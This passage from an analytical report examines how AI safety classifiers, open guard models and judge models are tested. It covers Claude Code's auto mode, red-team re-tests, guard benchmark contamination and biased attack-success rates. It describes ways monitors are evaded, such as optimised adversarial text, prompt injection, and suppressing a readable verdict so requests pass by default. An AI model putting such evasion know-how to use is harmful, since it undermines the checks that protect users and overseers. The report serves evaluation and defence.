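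| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The human figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%, because 1,053 different people made the decisions. The classifier's 89.0% could be much less precise, since Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If testers had seen nine commands equally often, and the classifier had always blocked eight and allowed one, it would also have scored 89%, but on effectively nine observations.

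The study probably made people look worse than they are at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Developers also have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant to allow, but that knowledge helps little when the commands are plainly dangerous, as they were in the study. On an ambiguous request like those in AmPermBench, the person who wrote it might do much better than the testers did.

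Other evidence suggests that real users aren't very careful either. They approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and in those sessions the human catch rate is zero.

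Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison uses real work with real consequences, but users chose their own mode and the rates apply only to flagged sessions, so differences in the work or in what the monitoring flagged could explain part of the gap.

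Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The testers' 13.6% average therefore depends on session length, and a company could lower the human rate its classifier is compared with by running longer sessions.

The baseline is fair for judging whether ordinary users would be safer with auto mode than with permission prompts. Auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, so they may attempt more dangerous actions. But at the study's rates, they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for auto mode to let through the same number as the testers would.

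Beating these testers is a poor minimum standard, though, because a classifier that caught only 20% of the commands would have done so, and few people would want to rely on it. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but notes that it still missed 11%. A reviewer who caught 95% would miss fewer than half as many. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

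The study also lacks a false-positive rate, although Anthropic could have compared the classifier with the testers on the many harmless prompts in each session.

### The re-test on unseen attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot before it became the default. Its researchers inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. They gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and withheld another set.

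Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Apollo ran the new version on the set that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks previously missed and missed about 2% of those previously caught. Across the shared and unseen sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

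Applied to 1,000 attacks with a starting miss rate of 12%, those changes would look like this:

| | Caught after the fix | Missed after the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Missed before | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The result is a miss rate of 7.8%, slightly above the published 7%. The difference could come from rounding or from the shared attacks, which count towards the 7% and which Anthropic was able to study while it made the changes. The unseen set's own miss rates would be better evidence, but Anthropic gives only the combined figures.

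The 2% loss cancels 18 of the 60 gains because it applies to the attacks the classifier already caught, a much larger group than those it missed. If it had started with a miss rate of 3%, a fix with the same recovery and loss rates would have recovered 15 attacks out of 1,000 and lost 19, making the classifier slightly worse. The break-even point is a starting miss rate of about 3.8%. As a classifier improves, its developers have to watch more closely for attacks that an update stops catching.

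The 18 lost catches also suggest that the classifier's ranking of actions may have changed, because a classifier that had only become stricter would still catch everything it caught before. Some of the 18 may be noise, however, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input. Running the old version twice would have shown how many verdicts change without any update.

Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate with the re-test, or new results on the three test sets from March, so the 0.4% and 17% figures describe the classifier before these changes. It also did not say how serious the newly missed attacks were.

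Still, this is stronger evidence than Anthropic's result of over 99% for the retrained Fable 5 classifier, which covered one known technique. An outside team wrote these attacks and withheld some of them, so the improvement can't come only from memorised examples. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates, so the numbers come only from Anthropic. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when developers release new versions of their monitors or when the monitored models become riskier.

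Anthropic warns that the 7% should not be read as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against hidden instructions (prompt injection). It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

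Even with a perfect score, the true success rate of attacks could be above zero, up to a limit like the one the rule of three gives. That limit depends on whether the ten runs of each scenario count as separate tests.

| Sample size used | What it assumes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | every run is independent | 0.4% |
| 72 | all ten runs of a scenario end alike | 4.1% |

The lower limit applies to how often these 72 scenarios would succeed if repeated many times. For new scenarios of the same kind, the limit should be close to 4%. Neither limit covers an attacker who studies auto mode and adapts. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested.

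The zero is also weak evidence about the classifier, because almost every attack failed without it. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts on each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. Auto mode then had about two attacks to stop, and even if it had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred in the runs with permission checks off.

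The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked the model's actions. That reviewer had far more successful attacks to prevent than auto mode did, so the test measures its effect better than auto mode's. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the result may no longer hold.

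Willison called for more independent confirmation of the zero result. On 27 August, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. If Trajectory Labs had added one scenario with that success rate to its 72, the total would have been about 8 successes in 730 attempts, or 1.1%, even though an attacker who knew the method could expect to succeed 80% of the time.

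## Open guard models: high benchmark scores and large drops on unfamiliar prompts

An open guard model is a safety classifier that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Outsiders can test these models as often as they like, which they can't do with Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal classifiers. An operator choosing a guard can also start from the scores its developer publishes, usually accuracy or F1 on public benchmarks.

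### What a published score contains

F1 combines precision with the catch rate, so it depends on the mix of test items. When a benchmark has few harmless prompts, a guard can score well by flagging everything. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, ran 35 open guards on the same benchmarks. On the XSafety benchmark, a guard that flagged every harmless prompt scored 96.0 out of 100. The best score among the 31 guards that flagged less than 95% of the harmless prompts was 67.5.

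An average over several benchmarks can also overstate a guard's performance. Qwen3Guard labels items safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator can block controversial items (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for the largest model, but this uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard in the same table.

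The benchmarks also differ in what counts as harmful. Strict mode scores higher than loose mode on Aegis (91.4 to 76.0) but lower on ToxicChat (68.9 to 82.8).

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young's November 2025 test, the source of the earlier confusion matrix, used 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of known jailbreaks, plainly worded harmful requests and harmless messages. Young's team wrote the other 145, of which 135 were harmful. Many of these presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or a corporate security check.

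| Guard model | Accuracy, all prompts | Harmful prompts correct | Harmless prompts correct | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
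| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% | not listed | not listed |

The accuracy of Qwen3Guard, the best guard overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were, and a guard that allowed everything would score those percentages. Catch rates, which can be estimated from the published totals, are a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new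 ones, so the difference in the share of harmless prompts does not explain most of the drop.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on the new prompts. But it was right only about half the time on both sets of prompts, and a guard that flagged prompts by tossing a coin would show no drop. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell by 37.9 points, yet it was nearly as accurate on the new prompts and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 34.3% for the older model.

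It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are attacks. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard's developer might reasonably have wanted it to allow both prompts.

### Leaked test items or harder prompts?

The drop may be due to benchmark contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training data. Public benchmarks are easy to download, and a guard trained on their prompts and labels can score well by memorizing them. Young raises this possibility but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

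The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, so they might be harder even for a guard that had never seen a benchmark. A guard can also learn the style of public attacks without seeing the exact test items. According to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), popular collections, including one that Young used, rely on dated, repetitive attack templates that many guards already recognise. Qwen3Guard had a further advantage because its policy treats jailbreaks as a separate category, and about three quarters of the harmful prompts in the study came from jailbreak collections.

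To confirm contamination, researchers first search the training data for test items, but outsiders often can't see that data. Oblakov and colleagues searched the training data for their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and found at least 27.1% of one Russian attack set and 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts. The guard caught 99.9% of the attacks in the Russian set but 88% of the same attacks in English. Leakage and the guard's mostly Russian training data may each explain part of that difference.

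Overlap between the training and test data shows that a guard could have memorised test items, but not how much this raised its score. To measure the effect, the developer can remove the overlapping material from the training data, retrain the guard and test it again. *StepGuard* (2026) compared its guard for AI agents with a version trained on filtered data and found no systematic decline, so overlap probably did not explain most of the guard's performance.

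Someone without the training data could instead test Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If it caught those but missed the professionally worded requests, the wording would be the more likely cause. If it missed both, memorisation would be more plausible. Young's prompts were both new and worded differently, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Newer guards in 2026

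Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so the study is difficult to replicate exactly. The comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers newer guards but uses different prompts. Across all its benchmarks, the median guard missed 22.2% of harmful items and flagged 22.7% of harmless ones.

It also gives some evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain Qwen3Guard's drop. On an unpublished set of Russian requests, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8% of the plain harmful requests and 15% of the disguised ones, and it flagged 3% and 5% of the corresponding harmless requests. If Alibaba had no access to that set, the guard must have learned more than the answers to public benchmarks.

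HiveTraceGuard-Pro itself had a different problem, flagging many more harmless replies when the material was unfamiliar. Its developers set aside 156 conversations before they began work and tested the finished guard on them once. It missed 9.0% of the attacks, slightly less than on the main development set, but flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two earlier sets. The harmless replies were mostly role-play written in response to jailbreak attempts, so the 56% is a poor estimate for ordinary traffic. Still, a test with only new attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

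A drop in score should be compared with a trivial baseline. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector that reached an F1 of 0.87 on their own 50 test prompts and 0.667 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Half of that benchmark is harmful and half is harmless, so a detector that flagged every prompt would also have scored 0.667.

### When the guard gives no verdict

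Two of the guards in Young's study sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Young calls this "helpful mode" and found it in 13.6% of replies from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of replies from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. In one case, a guard that should have classified a request for a fake news article began writing the article. This probably happens because developers build these guards from general-purpose chat models, and some prompts bring back the original behaviour.

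Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. In most systems, though, only the surrounding software receives the guard's reply, so the user would not see that text. The more common danger is that the software finds no verdict in the reply and has to handle the request without one.

Suppose the software blocks a request if the guard's reply contains the word "unsafe" and allows it otherwise. An essay, an empty reply or an error message would then let the request through. An attacker could get a harmful request past the guard by preventing a readable verdict, without getting the request classified as harmless.

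Young's results for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B suggest how much this default can matter. The guard reportedly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, yet it classified only 49.9% correctly. The missing 37.6% probably had no readable verdict. By the same reasoning, so did 8.6% of harmless prompts. If that is right, the system's performance depends heavily on the default:

| If the verdict is unreadable, the software | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
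|---|---|---|
| allows the request | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| blocks the request | 87.5% | 34.3% |

Unreadable replies would also be more than four times as common for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, so a missing verdict is a sign that the prompt may be harmful.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data, blocks the prompt whenever its classifier times out, returns an error or gives an unrecognised answer. Its developers accept the extra interruptions because they can't undo a leak. With this "fail-closed" design, however, a guard outage stops all traffic. An operator can reduce the disruption by retrying the classifier or sending the prompt to a second one, as long as the prompt stays blocked in the meantime.

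Forcing the guard to choose between two verdict words avoids unreadable replies, but the choice may be meaningless. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives the example of WildGuard, which does not begin its output with the verdict. Software that compares the probabilities of the two labels at the first position still returns a result, even though both are close to zero. The researchers therefore add the two probabilities and treat a low total as a format failure.

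A test of the guard has to count these failures too. Oblakov and colleagues score each guard only on the items where it gives a usable verdict. This is reasonable for comparing the guards' verdicts, but it can overstate how well a guard would protect a live system.

### Precision above the catch rate

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) tested 19 guards on rules drawn from more than 150 official policies in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. Language models wrote roughly equal numbers of examples that broke each rule and harmless examples on the same subjects.

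Precision was well above the catch rate across the fields. In social media, precision averaged 70.1% and the catch rate averaged 47.9%. When precision is higher than the catch rate, a guard misses more harmful items than it wrongly flags harmless ones. A guard with these averages would miss 52 of every 100 harmful items and flag about 20 of every 100 harmless ones. Kang and colleagues call this a conservative bias because the guards are reluctant to flag, but the effect is to let more harmful content through. When researchers use such guards to grade safety tests, these misses make the tested system look safer.

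Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful items, but a false-positive rate near 20% is already too high for most services. Whether a model is more likely to miss harmful items or flag harmless ones also varies by field. WildGuard caught 85.1% of harmful items about messaging, with about 69% precision, and 77.1% of those about finance, with over 98% precision. A lower threshold might therefore improve results for a finance service and worsen them for a messaging service.

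Adjusting the threshold also cannot easily fix a gap in what the guard learned. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of harmful cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of those based on the EU AI Act. Meta may never have intended it to enforce many of the Act's rules.

Guards that did well on ordinary items could also fail under attack. Kang and colleagues took items that the five strongest guards had all caught and added text optimised to mislead the guards. The larger Granite Guardian then missed 92.8% on average, while WildGuard missed 19.8%.

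### A guard trained for someone else's rules

Roblox, an online gaming platform, forbids 25 categories of content, including spam, some political material and attempts to move users to other platforms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents RobloxGuard-Eval, a benchmark based on this policy and released in December 2025. The benchmark has 2,872 conversations, and at least two of three policy experts had to agree on each label. The table compares F1 scores on RobloxGuard-Eval and BeaverTails, an older public benchmark.

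| Guard | BeaverTails | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 77.6% | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |

Four guards scored below 30% on the Roblox policy. Only 892 of the conversations break a rule, so flagging every conversation would have scored about 47%.

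Unfamiliar categories explain only part of this. The familiar categories of terrorism, sexual content and hate speech account for 274 of the 892 violations, yet Llama Guard 3's score means it caught at most 51 violations in total. Roblox may apply stricter rules within these categories, or the guard may have been poorly configured for the test. The published F1 scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

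Roblox's own guard gives clearer evidence that the policy matters. The same base model scored 79.6% on the Roblox benchmark when its training included synthetic examples that the company had generated from its rules, and 20.3% when it didn't. On BeaverTails the difference was only two points. The comparison favours Roblox, which wrote both the benchmark and the training examples, but it still shows that a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of performance under different rules.

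Results under unfamiliar rules can also be less stable. *DynaGuard* (2025) tests guards on user-defined policies. WildGuard's F1 on that test had a standard deviation of 18.6 points between runs, compared with less than 2 points on each of six standard benchmarks. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 32,460 human-labelled items in 15 categories and concluded that different threats need boundaries that are hard to combine in one model.

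Buyers can therefore rely on a guard's published score only for the publisher's policy and prompts. Before testing the guard on their own policy, they should try to reproduce one of its published scores, because a faulty installation can make a good guard score badly. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy in Young's study ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions around the prompt. The DynaGuard paper reports that NemoGuard had an F1 of 64.5% on a benchmark where its published score was 77.5%, and that some of its replies lacked the required verdict.

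The buyer can then label prompts and answers from its own service according to its own rules, and run them through the software it plans to use, with its actual time limits and default action. If the guard does badly, training it further on examples of those rules may help as much as it helped Roblox. The final test items should come from a different source than the training examples, and the buyer will still need to monitor the guard after launch.

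## Models that grade safety tests: how a lenient judge makes a system look safe

A safety test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so developers usually have a judge model grade them. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that drew an answer the judge graded as harmful. A harmful answer that a guard model misses reaches a user, but if the judge misses one during a test, the attack is counted as one the system resisted. A lenient judge therefore makes a system look safe, and developers have little reason to question a good result.

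### What the reported rate contains

If p is the true share of harmful answers, the judge reports

reported attack success = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

The share of responses a judge flags as unsafe includes both correct and mistaken flags, as a live classifier's refusal rate does. Missed unsafe responses lower this share, and false positives raise it. The two errors cancel when p, the true share of unsafe responses, equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates. The judge makes a system look safer than it is when p is above that point, and more dangerous when p is below it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same crossover in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

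For example, a judge that misses 50% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones would understate a system's rate of harmful answers when the true rate is above about 17%, and overstate it when the true rate is lower. A system that gives harmful answers 30% of the time would get a reported rate of 22%, and one that does so 10% of the time would get 14%, so the true gap of 20 points would shrink to 8.

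Papers sometimes call their attack success rates a lower or upper bound after checking the judge against human labels. Such a claim holds only on one side of the crossover, the true success rate at which the judge's misses and false flags cancel out. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) calls its rates conservative lower bounds because its judge missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones out of 270. It gives the miss rate as 9.6%, but that divides the misses by all 270 answers. The judge's precision of 94.4% implies that about 196 answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The false-positive rate is also about 13%, which puts the crossover near 50%. If those error rates hold throughout the study, its figures are lower bounds only for attacks that truly succeed more than half the time.

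The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for models that process audio, was too strict. In 500 answers, it wrongly flagged 43 as harmful and missed 3 that were harmful. It overstates the rate of harmful answers unless the true rate is above about 89%, so the reported rates can be treated as upper bounds in nearly every case.

In a test of a safety classifier, the judge's relevant miss rate is the one for harmful answers that the classifier let through. Suppose a classifier lets through 50 of 1,000 harmful answers. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers in general should find about 45 of the 50. But if the judge and the classifier had similar training, they may miss similar answers, and the judge might find only 20. The classifier's measured miss rate would then be 2% instead of 5%.

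### The same answers, retold as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. One was the judge released with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The other three, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, also work as live filters.

A language model then rewrote each answer as a story while keeping its meaning. People labelled the stories without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals in every case, but the judges' verdicts changed considerably. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for a system whose answers are actually harmful 30% of the time.

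| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, stories | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, stories | Reported success, original | Reported success, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 42% | 29% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 37% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 38% | 31% |

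With ShieldGemma as the judge, the reported rate of harmful outputs is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 22% before the rewrite and 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = about 12% after it. The rate falls by nearly half, although the actual harm has not changed. A developer who retrained a model and accidentally made its prose more literary could see the same drop and mistake it for an improvement in safety.

The HarmBench judge has become less accurate, but its reported rate moves closer to the true 30% because its misses now roughly cancel out its false flags. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

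The miss rates are rough because they come from only 50 harmful answers. WildGuard's rise from 1 miss to 6 could be chance, but the HarmBench judge's rise from 6 to 18 on the same material is less likely to be. Rewriting the answers as bullet points made little difference. A formal news style doubled the HarmBench judge's miss rate but hardly affected the other three judges.

When Eiras and colleagues altered the answers specifically to mislead the judges, all four missed more harmful answers, and WildGuard missed every one.

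The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict grading rubric and then a more lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Judges should follow a more lenient rubric, but this means two attack success rates are comparable only if the rubrics match.

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also make it more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the judge's instructions, stating for instance that low scores would lead to the tested model's retraining or that high scores would lead to its release. They tried three such sentences on three judges, and all nine combinations lowered the share of subtly harmful answers to HarmBench requests that the judge flagged as unsafe, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. In the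 largest shift, that share fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The judge in that case writes out its reasoning, but a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Leaving such information out of the instructions takes no extra work.

### A judge that flags too much

The opposite error also distorts safety tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with human labels on 6,642 answers. The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but its two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.

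The researchers argue that developers validate judges on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, then use them on quite different material. Attacks can produce garbled text, each model has its own style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. To test this, they collected answers to 100 HarmBench requests from four open models under five kinds of attack, ranging from asking directly to automated searches that try thousands of variations.

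The judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50% on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge scored 45% for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold couldn't fix this, because the judges had trouble ranking harmful answers above harmless ones. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge barely did so, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack.

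Many of the attacks' apparent successes were harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged. An attack on a request usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produced. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes are independent, an attack that collects 100 answers from a model that never gives a harmful one still has a 63% chance of at least one flag. With 1,000 answers, a flag is almost certain. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's main example, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

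An attack can also use the judge's scores to guide its search, and may then find answers that the judge rates as harmful but people don't.

### Who checks the answers that nobody flagged?

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a separate judge, a version of StrongREJECT, first scored every answer the attacks produced, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers explain that most attacks fail, so labelling the unflagged answers would have spent the budget on obvious refusals.

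The choice is understandable, but it means the study can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because no human looked at them. It also makes the other four judges look worse than they would on everything an attack produces. Their "near chance" accuracy was measured on a harder set, in which the easy refusals were gone and every harmless answer had already fooled one judge.

Of the answers StrongREJECT flagged in this set, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of its flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its chart of human scores also shows mostly harmless answers.) The human standard was not lenient, since raters counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

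Any operator who reviews only flagged items has the same problem, because the review measures precision but not the catch rate. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes it in software that searches health records for a disease. Investigators often read the charts of every patient the software flags, but few or none of the others.

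High precision can make missed cases harder to notice. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Someone who checked only a sample of the advertisements marked "remote" would have found the label almost always right, but in some groups of similar jobs, up to 26% of the unmarked advertisements were remote too.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, while people who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. On a later set, the language model acting as judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check that could fail a conversation never used those notes. Reviewing only flagged conversations would have revealed neither the defects nor the failure to use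 the judge's notes.

### Sampling the unflagged items

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of what the judge let pass, and scale up. If the sample covers n of the N unflagged items and contains k harmful ones, then

estimated misses = k × N / n

estimated catch rate = harmful items among the flagged / (harmful items among the flagged + estimated misses).

Checking a random sample of unflagged answers takes little work when harm is common in a safety test. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them harmful, and the judge has ShieldGemma's original error rates. The judge flags 220 answers, and human reviewers find that 150 of those are harmful. A random 100 of the 780 unflagged answers should contain about 19 more. Scaling up to all 780 gives an estimated 148 misses and a catch rate of about 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 41% to 61%. An afternoon of reading would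 show that the judge misses far too many harmful answers.

Catch rates are harder to check on live traffic. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the classifier catches 95 harmful requests and leaves 5 among about 995,000 unflagged ones. If people read 3,000 of those and find nothing harmful, there could still be nearly 1,000 misses, so the result supports a catch rate of only about 9%. To support a catch rate of 90%, they would have to read about 237,000 requests without finding a miss. At half a minute each, that would take nearly 2,000 hours for one day's traffic. A sample that large would also have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one of the five misses, in which case the reviewers would need to read more.

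Scores can make the search for misses more efficient. Tang and colleagues suggest a small random pilot, then heavier sampling in the score ranges where misses appear concentrated. Each item found then counts according to how likely it was to be chosen. If four of the five misses scored just below the threshold, in a band holding 1% of the unflagged traffic, reviewers could find all four by reading about 10,000 requests.

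In the researchers' simulations, this helped little unless misses clustered by score. A well-disguised harmful request may get a very low score, so every unflagged item needs some known chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores.

When harm is this rare, a hostile corpus is still the more practical way to measure the catch rate, but a modest random sample can find large failures that the corpus doesn't cover. For example, reading 3,000 unflagged requests would probably reveal a kind of harm that appears in one of every 1,000 of them.

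### Corrections and their limits

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false flags but doesn't restore the misses, so if the true success rate is p, the result is p × (1 − miss rate). With ShieldGemma's original error rates and a true success rate of 30%, the correction lowers the reported rate from 22% to 15%, which is further from the truth. The correction suits a judge that mostly over-flags, but with a lenient judge it makes the system look even safer.

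The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring that an attack worked. If 22% of flags are right and the answers are independent, it takes 13 flagged answers to be 95% sure that at least one is harmful. Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the number needed is probably higher.

A fuller correction, which Lee and colleagues trace to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, solves the reported-success formula for the true rate:

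p = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate).

For ShieldGemma this gives (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 30%, as it should. Both error rates must be estimated from human labels, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. With only the 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers that Eiras and colleagues used, the corrected 30% would have a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 48%, no matter how many answers the judge had graded.

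*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then small. For a check that flags nothing, like the one on the ordering agent, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Correcting a judge's results with out-of-date error rates can make them less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. If the tested model starts answering in stories, ShieldGemma reports a harmful-answer rate of about 12%, although the true rate is still 30%. Correcting that figure with error rates measured on the original answers lowers it to about 4.5%. The labelled answers used to measure error rates therefore have to come from the same model, under the same attacks, as the answers in the test.

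Adding judges doesn't remove the need for those labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. Asking a judge to reconsider is no safer. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, nine leading models reversed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts under simple pushback, and the reversals almost always made the verdicts less accurate overall.

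*A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. The judges still get three in ten verdicts wrong, and some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests based on how well the judges did on them.

Dropping difficult requests also narrows what the test covers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were unreliable on harmful advice in regulated fields such as finance and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. A benchmark limited to requests that judges grade reliably could leave out the subtler harms, so a system that handles those badly could still score well.

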